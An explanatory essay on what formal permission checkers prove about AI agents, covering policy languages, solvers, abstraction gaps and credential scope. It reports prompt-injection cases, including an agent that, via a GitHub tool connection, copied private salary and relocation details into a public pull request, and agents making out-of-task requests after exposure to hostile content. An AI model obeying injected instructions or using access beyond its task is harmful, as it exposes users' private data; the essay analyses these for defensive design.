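# What formal permission models leave out when an AI agent is verified safe

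## What a permission checker proves, and about what

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model reads text and chooses an action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. Most useful actions use a service that belongs to somebody, such as a code host, a mail server or a cloud store, so the agent needs permission, and the people who run the agent have to decide how much to give it.

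A permission checker is a program that takes a simplified description of who may do what, called the permission model, and a property that somebody wants to be true of it, such as "every write needs a credential". It either proves the property or returns a case that violates it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, has run such a checker over its customers' access policies since the late 2010s, and in 2026 several agent frameworks were released with machine-checked guarantees. The proof is always about the model, so whether it supports any conclusion about the running system depends on what the model leaves out.

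### Requests, policies and credentials

Access control describes a request in four terms. The principal is the person or program making the request. The action is the operation requested, and the resource is what it would act on, such as a file, repository or mailbox. The context includes the time of day, the network address the request came from, and whether the user logged in with a second factor. The documentation for Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, combines these terms in one question: "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?"

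A policy is the set of rules that determines whether a request is allowed. In Cedar, a rule begins with "permit" or "forbid", followed by the principals, actions and resources it covers, and may end with "when" and "unless" conditions (*AutoCedar*, 2026). AWS also has an older policy language with much the same parts, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues formalize in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. In that language, requests are denied by default. An allow rule overrides the default, a deny rule overrides any number of allow rules, and the order of the rules does not matter.

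Rules about principals are no use to a service that cannot tell who is asking. Hence credentials: a credential is a key, token or role that a service accepts as proof that its holder may make a request. The scope of a credential is the set of actions, resources and conditions for which it is good. (In Cedar's documentation "scope" is the name of something else, the opening part of a rule.)

Scopes vary widely in how much access they grant. GitHub, the code-hosting service, issues two kinds of personal access token. A classic token with the "repo" scope opens all the data in every private repository its owner can reach, and when GitHub (2022) introduced the second kind, the fine-grained token, it noted that classic tokens gave this access "in perpetuity". A fine-grained token can be limited to chosen repositories, and its owner sets each of more than 50 permissions to no access, read, or read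 and write. Neither kind can give its holder more access than the owner has, but even the narrowest fine-grained token can read every public repository on the site, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*.

### Three inputs and two outputs

Backes and colleagues built Zelkova, the checker that AWS runs many millions of times a day, and they explain it with a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets anybody read anything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Each policy turns into a formula over a principal *p*, an action *a* and a resource *r*, and the formula is true exactly when the policy grants the request. Slightly tidied, they are:

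```
X:  a = getObject  and  ( (p = students and r = Exam.pdf)
                       or (p = tas and (r = Exam.pdf or r = Answer.pdf)) )

Y:  a = getObject  and  r is in the folder cs240/
                   and  not (p = students and r = Answer.pdf)
```

Here the two formulas are the model. A property could be that Y allows everything X allows, or in logic, "X implies Y, for every *p*, *a* and *r*". This is true, and Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova proves it. The reverse, "Y implies X", is false because some requests make Y true and X false. One such counterexample is a request for Answer.pdf from a passer-by who is neither a student nor an assistant. Y denies the answers only to students, so whoever wrote it has published the whole folder to everyone else, and is much more likely to notice the mistake from one concrete request than from studying the rules.

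A check takes a model and a property and produces a proof or a counterexample. It also has a third input, the assumptions, which are easier to overlook because nobody types them in. These are facts about the world that must hold for the proof to mean anything outside the model. Cedar, for instance, decides each request from facts that the application supplies, and according to Cedar's documentation, the application is responsible for gathering all the relevant ones. If the application leaves out Juan's membership in a group, Cedar will decide correctly based on the facts it received, but those facts won't describe Juan accurately.

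Nearly every check of this kind makes a second assumption, that something enforces the policy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems through which users can set an agent's permissions. Eleven of them ground their policies in formal methods, but none proves that its enforcement code is correct. Some designers do state this assumption. For example, *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a checker for agents, assumes that every security-relevant effect passes through its gateway and that the software behind the gateway never exceeds what the checker granted.

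### Three ways to reach a verdict

Zelkova gives its formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values of the variables that make a formula true. To prove a property, the checker submits the model together with the negation of the property. If the solver finds values, they are the counterexample; if it establishes that there are none, the property holds. The survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* illustrates the method with the formula "not (a ≥ 3), and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5)". The solver first replaces a ≥ 3 with the true-or-false variable p1 and a ≥ 5 with p2, which gives "not p1, and (p1 or p2)", and a search procedure proposes p1 false and p2 true. An arithmetic component rejects this, since no number is at least 5 and also below 3, and adds the clause "p1 or not p2". The search then finds nothing, so the original formula has no solution. Such a result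 rules out every request that the variables can express, including requests for files that nobody has created yet, without trying them one by one. It no longer covers all cases if the encoding caps the size of things in advance, which is why Backes and colleagues call an earlier analysis of access policies unsound. Because the solver must cover every case, some questions might take impractically long. In practice Zelkova settles 99% of them in under 160 milliseconds, and *Cedar* (2024) describes a language restricted so that there is always a definite answer for the solver to compute.

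A model checker suits systems that change over time. The model is a graph in which each node is a state of the whole system and each edge is a step from one state to another. The property is a formula about paths through the graph, for example "along every path, no state is ever bad". The program searches the graph exhaustively, and if it reaches a bad state, it prints the path that led there. Edmund Clarke, one of the method's inventors, says in Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, *Turing Lecture*, that some people use model checking for these paths alone. A persistent difficulty is size, because ten components with ten states each can produce ten billion states between them, and clever encodings only delay the problem. Bounded model checking, a popular workaround, checks every path up to some length *k* but none beyond it. Any counterexample it finds is a real path in the graph. If it finds none,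 a longer one may still exist unless *k* is large enough to span the graph, and working out how large that is tends to be hard. An exhaustive search covers every case in a finite graph, but somebody may have made that graph small on purpose (three users, two messages). For this reason, *Formal verification (security models)*, from the agent framework OpenClaw, warns that a passed check implies nothing beyond the modelled bounds.

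To use a proof assistant, a person or, quite often now, an AI system writes a proof script. The assistant expands the script into a complete formal proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe this process for Lean, the best-known current example. Because the kernel checks the finished proof, the more complex software that builds it can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through. A proof can use induction to cover infinitely many cases, such as any number of agents or runs of any length. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, contrasts proof with testing in de Moura (2026), *Lean*, using the example of a compression library that an AI system translated into Lean and then proved correct "for every possible input". A proof assistant does not normally produce a counterexample, so when a proof attempt fails, the property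 may be false or the prover may have missed the argument.

All of these tools are software and can have bugs, but they belong to the trusted base, the parts of a system that a proof assumes to be correct and does not check. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program running in the same process make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including "false". Lean's recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrustworthy sources was immune. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a newer remedy for solvers, in which the solver must produce a certificate with its verdict and a separate program, itself proved correct, checks the certificate. Using certificate checkers written by AI agents, the project removed the solver Z3 from the trusted base of Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs, on the packages it evaluated.

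This makes it harder for a tool to report a proof that does not exist, but it does nothing to prevent a proof of the wrong statement. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement."

### An agent that looks after repositories

Suppose a small company has an agent maintain two GitHub repositories, one public and one private. Strangers file bug reports and requests as free-text issues on the public repository. The agent reads the issues, changes the code, and replies in public comments. It does all of this with a single repository token.

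A language model cannot reliably tell text it should act on from text it should only read, and a stranger can write an issue that contains instructions for the agent. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a similar coding assistant that downloads and runs a hostile program because a project's description contained instructions to do so, and advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This risk is a large part of why permission checking is appealing, since nobody has to predict what the agent will try. The checker considers every request the agent could make, including foolish and hostile ones, and determines which the rules allow.

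In the following permission model for the company, *x* stands for any principal, either the agent or one of the strangers, and *r* stands for either repository.

```
1.  holds(x, token)        if and only if  x = agent
2.  can(x, read, public)   always
3.  can(x, post, public)   always
4.  can(x, read, private)  if and only if  holds(x, token)
5.  can(x, post, private)  if and only if  holds(x, token)
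6.  can(x, write, r)       if and only if  holds(x, token)
```

"Post" means opening an issue or adding a comment, and "write" means changing the code. The company wants two properties:

```
W.  For every x and r:  if can(x, write, r) then holds(x, token)
R.  For every x:        if can(x, read, private) then x = agent
```

W is line 6 read in one direction. R takes two steps. To check it, a solver looks for an *x* that can read the private repository and is not the agent. By line 4 such an *x* holds the token, but by line 1 the holder of the token is the agent, which is a contradiction. No such *x* exists, so the verdict is "verified safe". If someone had written "always" on line 6 by mistake, the solver would have returned a counterexample to W in which *x* is a stranger and *r* is the public repository. A real organisation has thousands of rules instead of six lines, and its proofs are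 far from obvious, but the logic is the same.

Nothing in that argument involved GitHub. Joseph Sifakis, in his part of the lecture with Emerson and colleagues, calls a model faithful when a checkable relation ties it to the system, so that whatever holds of the model holds of the system too. Chip designers come close, because software can generate the model directly from the design of the circuit. The six lines above have no such pedigree. A person wrote them from a general idea of how tokens work. Any difference between a model and the real system that can change the verdict is an abstraction gap, and even in a model this small there is room for one in at least six places:

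1. Line 1 gives the token a holder but no scope, so the model is the same whether the token opens two repositories or two hundred.
2. The right-hand sides mention only the token, while the conditions in a real policy may also turn on a network address, a group, a branch or the hour.
3. Each line judges a single request, which leaves no place for what the agent can bring about by a chain of requests that are each allowed.
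4. The model takes it for granted that the service or device enforcing the rules behaves as the lines do.
5. There is no clock in the model, though people grant, widen and revoke permissions after the check has run.
6. W and R may both be true, of the model and of GitHub, without amounting to what the company meant by "safe".

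## When leaving out detail is safe and when it is not

None of these six gaps alone makes a proof worthless. Every model leaves things out, because no solver could search a complete model of a system like GitHub. Whether an omission does harm depends mostly on whether it makes the model allow more than the real system does, or less. Three sets are enough to state this exactly.

### Over-approximation and under-approximation

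Let R be the set of behaviours the real system can produce, M the set the model allows, and B the set the property forbids. A behaviour is a single request that goes through in the case of a policy, or a whole sequence of steps in the case of a system that changes over time. One description in a model, such as "the agent reads the store", may stand for many real requests, made at any hour and from any network, and M contains all of them.

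A checker compares M with B and never sees R. If M and B have no member in common, the verdict is "safe"; otherwise the checker returns a member of both. To conclude anything about R, a reader needs one more fact:

```
If R is contained in M, and M has no member in B,
      then R has no member in B.                  ("safe" carries over)

If M is contained in R, and x is in both M and B,
      then x is in both R and B.                  (a violation carries over)
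```

When M contains every behaviour in R, the model is an over-approximation and the checker is sound, meaning that a "safe" verdict is always true of the real system. A reported violation may be a false alarm, because the behaviour may be in M but not in R. When R contains every behaviour in M, the model is an under-approximation and the checker is complete, meaning that every violation it reports can happen in the real system. However, a "safe" verdict does not rule out violations among the real behaviours missing from M.

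Often neither R nor M contains the other. In the company's six-line model, no stranger ever holds a stolen copy of the token. Strangers do steal tokens, so R has members that M lacks. The model also lets anybody post on the public repository "always", but GitHub lets an owner lock a discussion, so some members of M are not in R. Neither verdict about such a model carries over to the real system without further argument.

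The theory behind this is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for tools that work out facts about a program without running it. Such a tool might keep only the range of each variable. If a variable can only be 3 or 8, the tool records "between 3 and 8", which covers both values but also includes others. The range excludes 0, so the tool can prove that dividing by the variable never divides by zero. But if the forbidden value is 5, the tool raises a false alarm, because 5 is in the range. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, calls an abstraction complete when it leaves out nothing relevant to the property, so that the property can be proved whenever it is true. No automatic tool can guarantee this for every program without sometimes running forever or missing errors.

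People who analyse programs by running them typically call a tool sound if it warns only of true bugs, as Smaragdakis (2016) points out, which is nearly the opposite of how the word is used here. Soundness also depends on what is being analysed. Cousot observes that model checking may be sound on the model and unsound on the system. For Cedar, AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports Lean proofs of both soundness and completeness, but the R in those proofs is the set of requests that Cedar's rules allow. It doesn't include what an application does after Cedar returns a decision.

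Cedar's designers could prove something about R because they had defined the language themselves. Nobody has such a definition for a rack of routers from several vendors, so the best available method is to sample the routers' behavior. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) run a network in a trusted simulator or emulator and record the routes it settles on. They then use a solver to check whether the model can produce exactly those routes, and whether it can produce any others. The model is unsound if it can't produce the recorded routes, since it excludes real behavior, and incomplete if it can produce others, since it allows behavior that doesn't occur. They state that passing every test certifies only the scenarios tested.

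### Allow rules and deny rules

Leaving out a condition is cautious when it belongs to an allow rule, but not when it belongs to a deny rule. The system grants a request if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does. Without its condition, an allow rule matches more requests, so the model permits everything the real system does and possibly more. A deny rule also matches more requests without its condition, so the model can refuse access that the real system grants.

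In the smallest case, suppose the company now has two agents and keeps customer backups in a store that no agent is supposed to read. The store's policy has two rules. One, left over from an earlier project, allows both agents to read. The other denies reading from outside the office network. Each agent can make a request from inside or outside that network, so there are four possible requests. The checker cannot interpret network addresses, so its author has to decide what to do with the deny rule.

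| Request to read the store | Real policy | Model with the deny rule's condition dropped | Model with the deny rule dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, office network | goes through | refused | goes through |
| Agent 1, elsewhere | refused | refused | goes through |
| Agent 2, office network | goes through | refused | goes through |
| Agent 2, elsewhere | refused | refused | goes through |
| "No agent can read the store" | false | "safe", wrongly | four violations, two of them false alarms |

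If the model leaves out only the deny rule's condition, the rule refuses every read. M is then empty and avoids any B, so the company gets its proof even though both agents can read the backups from the office. If the model leaves out the whole deny rule, M contains all four requests, including R. Two of the four reported violations could never happen, but the other two are real, and anyone who looks into them will find the leftover rule.

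The company could also have granted the same two requests with a single rule that allows both agents to read from the office network. Deleting the condition from that rule gives a model that grants all four requests, which errs on the safe side. The same deletion therefore causes opposite errors in two equivalent policies, and someone who tested it only on allow rules would miss the unsafe error.

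To over-approximate access, each allow rule in the model must match at least as much as the real one, and each deny rule at most as much. If the checker cannot interpret a condition, it should treat the condition as met in an allow rule and as unmet in a deny rule, so that the deny rule never applies. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) describes a checker for AWS accounts that works this way. Its model contains no network layer. In one example, an allow rule and a deny rule for the same action each depend on the requester's network address. The checker treats the request as coming from inside the range when it evaluates the allow rule and from outside it when it evaluates the deny rule. No single request could be both, since the two rules show the same placeholder address, but each assumption errs towards more access. Shevrin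 and Margalit concede that this produces false alarms, such as attacks from addresses that nobody in the organisation uses. They think these are still worth reporting, because a later change to the network could make the attack possible even if the policies stay the same.

Each further negation reverses the direction again. In Cedar, for example, a checker that can't interpret an "unless" condition should treat it as unmet in a permit rule and as met in a forbid rule. The software company Stedi describes a checker for AWS policies that leaves conditions out of scope. If a policy has only allow rules, this omission can only increase the access that the model shows. If the policy also has deny rules, the safety of the omission depends on whether the checker treats a rule without its condition as always applying or never applying.

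The property matters as well as the rule. Some properties require access instead of forbidding it. Backes and colleagues mention one: Amazon GuardDuty, a service that looks for threats in customers' accounts, uses Zelkova to confirm that a new customer's policy gives the service the permissions it needs. For this purpose a model with too much access is the dangerous kind, because it can prove that a request will go through when the real policy would refuse it. A comparison of two policies needs both directions at once. To prove that policy Y allows everything policy X allows, a checker must err towards more access in X and towards less in Y:

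```
real X  ⊆  model of X  ⊆  model of Y  ⊆  real Y        (⊆: is contained in)
```

Suppose X allows reading on weekdays, Y allows it from the office, and the checker can't interpret either condition. If it treats both as met, the two models are identical and the comparison succeeds. But the real X allows an agent to read from outside the office on a Tuesday, which the real Y forbids.

Deny rules cause a related problem when the policy is in use. *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) gives a policy that denies doctors access to a log and permits everyone else. If the software that assembles a doctor's request leaves out the role, the deny rule does not match and the request succeeds. The paper calls a policy language safe if adding true facts to a request can never turn a grant into a refusal, and it proves that a core subset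 of XACML, a standard policy language, is not safe. A safe language only requires that requests contain nothing false, while an unsafe one also requires the software to include every relevant fact. A permission model that assumes every request carries the requester's role excludes the missing-role failure, so a checker that uses the model will not find it.

### Why tools leave real behaviours out

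Soundness is easy to achieve alone but hard to combine with few false alarms. A model that admits every conceivable behaviour is sound for every system, but a checker built on it will report a violation of any property that forbids anything, even if the system satisfies that property.

*In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by Livshits and colleagues (2015), gives the clearest account of how designers avoid this problem. It concerns tools that analyse whole programs, and its main example is "eval", a JavaScript command that runs a piece of text as code. A tool that reads the program in advance often cannot tell what the text will be. To stay sound, it must assume that the text could do anything, and then it can rule out very little about the rest of the program. It also becomes slow, because it has to compute large, imprecise results. Practical tools therefore treat "eval" as doing nothing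 unless they can work out the text. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program tool that made no deliberate unsound choices like this, and they complain that published papers tend to mention such choices in passing if at all. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, add that designers also give up soundness to spare programmers the work of writing annotations for the tool. They found the effects of these decisions poorly understood, and made what they describe as the first systematic effort to document and evaluate them for one analyser.

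Livshits and colleagues accept some under-approximation. They propose the word "soundy" for a tool that over-approximates most features, under-approximates a few that experts know to be troublesome, and comes with a list of those few. Readers need the list to know what a "safe" verdict covers. Let U be the behaviours that use a listed feature. The tool guarantees that every member of R outside U is in M, so "safe" means that no member of R outside U is forbidden. Somebody who has the list can examine U by other means or switch the listed features off, which empties U and restores the full guarantee.

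This works only if U is small or avoidable. The manifesto itself says that very few JavaScript programs above a certain size do without "eval", so a guarantee that is "sound except for eval" applies to hardly any large program. Agents have a close equivalent in the shell tool, which runs whatever command the model writes. If a permission model covers the mail and file tools but treats the shell as doing nothing, it leaves most of what an attacker would want in U.

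### Proving that something is wrong

An under-approximation can show that a system is broken, but not that it is safe. Testing is an everyday example, as *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* notes. Each test run is a real behaviour of the system, so any failure it reveals is real, but testing leaves out every run that nobody tried.

Peter O'Hearn gave this kind of reasoning a logic of its own in 2020, under the name incorrectness logic. The older logic, due to Tony Hoare, uses statements of the form {P} c {Q}, meaning that if program c starts in a state described by P and finishes, it finishes in a state described by Q. Q may describe unreachable states too, so it is an over-approximation. O'Hearn's statements have square brackets, and [P] c [Q] means that c can reach every state in Q from some state in P. Q may omit reachable states but may not include unreachable ones.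 A short program in Bruni and Gori (2024), *Program analysis*, shows the difference:

```
Program:   if x is even then y := 42

{y = 0} program {y = 42}                  false: an odd x leaves y at 0
[y = 0] program [y = 42]                  false: nothing leads to x = 1, y = 42
[y = 0] program [y = 42 and x is even]    true
```

The last line doesn't cover odd values of x, but it still proves that the program has a bug if y = 42 is a forbidden state. Bruni and Gori reproduce a slide of O'Hearn's that explains the trade-off. A proof of correctness may drop information along a path but has to cover every path, while a proof of a bug may skip some paths but has to keep the information along the ones it follows. Dropping a condition from an allow rule loses information along a path and produces false alarms, whereas dropping paths produces missed violations.

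Incorrectness logic was developed for practical reasons. Bruni and Gori describe a setting at Facebook in which engineers submit more than 100,000 changes a week, warnings should arrive within 15 minutes, and a tool that raises false alarms loses credibility. Incorrectness logic makes it possible to prove, under stated assumptions, that a tool raises no false alarms. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) presents Pulse-X, an analyser based on this logic. The bugs it found in large programs included 15 new ones.

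Bounded checking examines only the paths through a model that have at most k steps. Call this set M(k). M(k) is contained in M, so a violation within the bound is a violation of the model, and if M is contained in R, it can really happen. Finding no violation within the bound does not rule out one on a longer path, which is why Cousot lists bounded model checking among the unsound methods. In Shevrin and Margalit's main example, a thief has the credentials of an AWS administrator who can neither read a classified store nor change their own permissions. But the administrator can create new roles, and the thief uses one to reach the data in five steps, so a check that stopped at four would report no attack.

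Their checker raises the bound one step at a time. For each k, it writes out k steps of the model as a formula, adds the requirement that the k-th step violates the property, and passes the result to a solver. Increasing k forever would never prove safety, so the checker also uses k-induction. If the first k steps are safe, and any k safe steps in a row can only lead to another safe step, then every step is safe. For the company's token and k = 1, the checker would have to show that no stranger holds the token at the start, and that no single step can give it to a stranger when no stranger already holds it. A run can therefore end with "no attack up to depth k" or with "no attack exists". The two look alike in a report, but only the second is a proof of safety, and it covers only the model.

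### Whether security can do without soundness

Livshits and colleagues count security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. This is easy to accept for a scanner that looks for holes, because somebody can close every hole it finds and nobody treats an empty report as a guarantee. But when a permission checker reports "safe", people act on the result by giving the agent its credential. AWS tells customers that when its analyser does not flag a storage bucket as public, "all public requests are denied". That statement would be false if the model left out even one real request.

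Omissions are more dangerous here than in ordinary software for two reasons. Attackers look for omitted behaviours, so even one that ordinary users rarely or never encounter can matter. The harm is also hard to undo. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi observe that published data cannot easily be retracted, and conclude that it is usually better to prevent unwanted access than to grant it. For a checker, this means preferring a false alarm to a false "safe".

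The best objection to insisting on soundness is that users stop heeding a checker that raises too many false alarms. If thirty-eight of a sound checker's forty alarms are false, its users will learn to dismiss them all, including the two real ones, and the store will stay open even though the theorem is correct. This is a serious objection to crude over-approximation, but it has less force against soundness itself. Access policies have no loops or "eval", and they largely lack the other conditions that drive program analysers to compromise. Cedar's designers kept the language small enough to get both soundness and completeness. Zelkova returns "unknown" for a construct it cannot handle, which leaves the user without an answer but does not mislead them. For the question of whether a policy allows a given kind of request, insisting on soundness seems right and practical.

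Leaving out detail is much less safe when the question is what somebody could achieve through a series of permitted steps, which no algorithm can decide in general. Shevrin and Margalit's checker addresses that question with a model that makes the attacker's circumstances too favourable: stolen credentials never expire, remote login to any server always works, and an attacker who can rewrite a policy always gets the most permissive version. The model also leaves out some of the attacker's methods. It includes only the AWS actions that alter how policies are evaluated and those that figure in known attacks, and it caps the number of new resources and stolen identities. Shevrin and Margalit say that it will miss exploits nobody has modelled yet. Even a completed proof from this checker would therefore show only that no attack can be assembled from the listed actions within those caps, whatever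 the firewall settings. Such a result is soundy in the manifesto's sense, and a security team can use it if they also receive the list of actions and the caps.

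## Credentials recorded without their scope

The simplest model of an agent contains one fact about each credential: the agent holds it or it doesn't. The company's six-line model is of this kind. Two properties that sound alike come apart here:

```
Presence:  No action happens without a credential.
Scope:     The credential permits no more than the task needs.
```

A yes-or-no fact is enough to prove that a credential is present, as it was for the company's property W. This proof is useful because it catches a rule that somebody forgot to protect.

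The fact "holds(agent, token)" can't prove a token's scope, however good the checker is, because a token for one repository and a token for two hundred both become that same fact. When two configurations produce the same model, the checker receives the same input and must return the same verdict for both. If the property is true of one configuration and false of the other, one of those verdicts is wrong.

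According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a formal check can establish that a record of delegation exists and that credentials expire. Whether the record matches what the person intended, or the expiry date suits the task, is a question about meaning, and a checker can help only after somebody translates the intention into formal terms. A checker can verify scope once somebody has written down what the task needs.

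### Two tokens and three models

Suppose the company now owns twelve repositories, two of them private, and the agent's only job is to fix bugs in a public one called "site". The company can give the agent a wide token, which lets it read and write in all twelve, or a narrow token, which lets it do so only in "site".

We can compare the two tokens by counting the rights each grants, where a right is one action on one repository. We assume the service offers three actions: read, write and administer (changing settings or deleting the repository). Anyone can read a public repository, so we don't count those reads. That leaves 26 rights: reading the two private repositories, writing to all twelve and administering all twelve. The task needs only one of these, writing to "site". The wide token grants 14 and the narrow token grants 1. If S is the set of rights the token grants and T is the set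 the task needs, the scope property is "S is contained in T".

A model that records only whether an agent holds a token omits the token's scope, S, so the modeler has to decide what the token permits. A cautious modeler assumes it grants every right the service offers. One who trusts the documentation assumes it permits only the declared task. A third option is to replace the record of presence with a list of the repositories and actions the token actually covers.

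| How the model represents the token | Wide token (13 rights too many) | Narrow token (none too many) |
|---|---|---|
| As every right the service offers | flagged, 25 excess rights | flagged wrongly, 25 excess rights |
| As the declared task | passed wrongly | passed |
| As its own repositories and actions | flagged, 13 excess rights | passed |

The every-right model is an over-approximation. It correctly flags the wide token, although 12 of the 25 excess rights it reports are false alarms about administration. But it would flag any token the company could issue, so someone who replaces the wide token with the narrow one gets an identical report, and will probably stop reading the reports. The declared-task model is worse because it defines the token's rights as T, so the checker ends up proving that T is contained in T, which is true whatever the token gives access to. Under all three models,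 the checker proves the presence property for both tokens.

The wide token is realistic. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe an agent connected to GitHub with a classic token that has the "repo" scope. The agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository. They also cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed.

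Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated how an agent with such a token can leak private data. The researchers set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected an agent to it with a single credential. The credential let the agent read the private repositories and open pull requests (proposed code changes) in the public one, where anyone could see them. The agent put private details, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, in a public pull request. Every request carried a valid token, so the presence property held. The company's property R also held, because only the agent read the private repositories. Invariant Labs found no flaw in GitHub's server code.

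According to Parkinson and colleagues, a fine-grained token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the leak. Invariant Labs also offered a rule that confines an agent to one repository per session. The rule doesn't narrow the token's access, so a model needs the session's history as well as the token's rights to represent it. GitHub (2025) later began scanning the tool calls its server receives in public repositories for exposed secrets, which doesn't change what a token can access either.

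A controlled experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The agents had already been exposed to hostile content and were making requests outside their task. With broad credentials, 1,649 of the sampled requests went through, while none did under three arrangements with scoped credentials. The result covers only limits on which actions and resources a credential allows, which a presence model does not record.

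### Actions and resources

A checker can determine which actions a credential allows on which resources if the model lists them as pairs, such as "write, site". Separate lists of actions and resources are not enough, because if a token allows reading repository A and writing to repository B, the lists "read, write" and "A, B" would also allow writing to A. The checker also needs the service's own table of what each named permission authorises, because a name like "repo" gives very little information.

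Somebody must then write down T, and language models are not yet reliable at it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models were asked to infer the permissions for a task. They left out necessary permissions and granted unused or sensitive ones.

Even a correct T can be impossible to match, because services grant rights in bundles. When no bundle fits the task exactly, the most we can require is a minimal grant, one that contains no smaller grant sufficient for the task. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables to test how often a task has only one minimal grant. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, 30% to 33% of tasks had at least two. For Google the figure was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these rates may differ from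 what working agents encounter.

One of Xu's examples is reading the project metadata of BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Two minimal grants allow this. The "bigquery" grant authorises 286 operations across 10 services, including writes, while a read-only credential for the whole cloud platform authorises 565 operations across 27 services. A checker with the full set of operations for each grant can prove that both are minimal, but somebody still has to decide whether the company is more worried about damage or disclosure.

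Reducing a permission's scope to a single number can hide differences in scope. Microsoft assigns almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. Either of two level 4 permissions is enough for one of Xu's tasks, but one reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11. A model that stored the level instead of the set of endpoints would treat them as equal.

### Issuer, audience and subject

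A scope can also restrict who may present a credential and which service should accept it. These restrictions matter most when the credential is a signed statement. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for repositories, gives each job a short-lived signed token. The job can exchange this token for an AWS role, which is a set of permissions in an AWS account. The token has an issuer (whoever signed it), an audience (the service it is meant for) and a subject (by default, the repository and branch the job belongs to). The role's owner writes a trust policy that checks these fields.

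Every repository on GitHub shares the same issuer, and jobs that use AWS's standard login step share the same audience. Only the subject distinguishes the company's jobs from a stranger's. GitHub instructs owners to define at least one condition so that untrusted repositories can't request access, but many owners checked only the audience, which left their roles open to any repository on the site.

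Two teams found such roles independently. Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) reports a test of more than 500 roles from over 275 AWS accounts. Some accepted a job from an unrelated repository, though Datadog doesn't say how many. Rijal, Nipper and Emek, in *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*, expected to find one or two organisations with such roles and found several within hours, including AWS. One of AWS's open roles published software images for a collection of code examples, and an older one was labelled "admin".

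All these roles satisfied the presence property, and their credentials were short-lived and correctly signed. To find the error, a checker must treat the three fields as variables and let the subject range over every repository on GitHub. If the model contains only the company's twelve repositories, a missing subject test makes little or no difference to the verdict, because the outside repositories that the role would admit aren't in the model.

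The checker also needs as input the field that separates one customer from another, which varies by issuer. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* distinguishes private issuers, which belong to one organisation, from shared ones. Testing the issuer is enough for a private issuer, but the policy for a shared one must also test another field, which is the subject for GitHub and GitLab and the audience for Pulumi Cloud. AWS now rejects new or edited roles that lack the required test, but it doesn't check existing roles until somebody edits them. It also can't determine which repository an owner intended, so the new rule mostly guarantees that a test is present.

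A test that requires an exact subject can also admit the wrong party. Until recently, GitHub's subjects contained only names, so if an owner gave up a name, whoever registered it next could obtain tokens with the same subject. GitHub (2026) added permanent numbers to the subject for repositories created after 15 July 2026, but older repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them. A model that treats a repository's name as its identity leaves out the possibility that someone else will reuse the name.

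The audience field can also stop a service from accepting a token issued for a different service. This works only if the receiving service checks the field, so besides facts about each token, the model needs to record whether each service rejects tokens issued for other services.

### Arguments and amounts

Many tools get their credentials through OAuth, the web's standard method for letting one program act for a user at another service. An OAuth scope usually names an operation. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants to send $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user to allow transfers, but that permission doesn't specify the amount or recipient, or prevent a second transfer. When they simulated calls that kept the permitted operation but changed its arguments, checks on the operation alone allowed every call.

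Tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools, have the same limitation. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) notes that MCP defines no way to limit a user's consent to specific parameters. A proof that binds a token to its rightful holder doesn't provide that limit. In one standard scheme, which Silverlock describes in *The Agent Access Model*, the proof covers a request's method and address but not its body or the tool's arguments.

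A checker can account for an action's arguments only if the formal model has a variable for each one, so that "the agent can transfer" becomes "the agent can transfer this amount to this recipient". For an ordinary transfer permission, the checker will then correctly report that the agent can send any amount to anybody. The more detailed model exposes this excess authority, but something outside the model has to enforce a limit.

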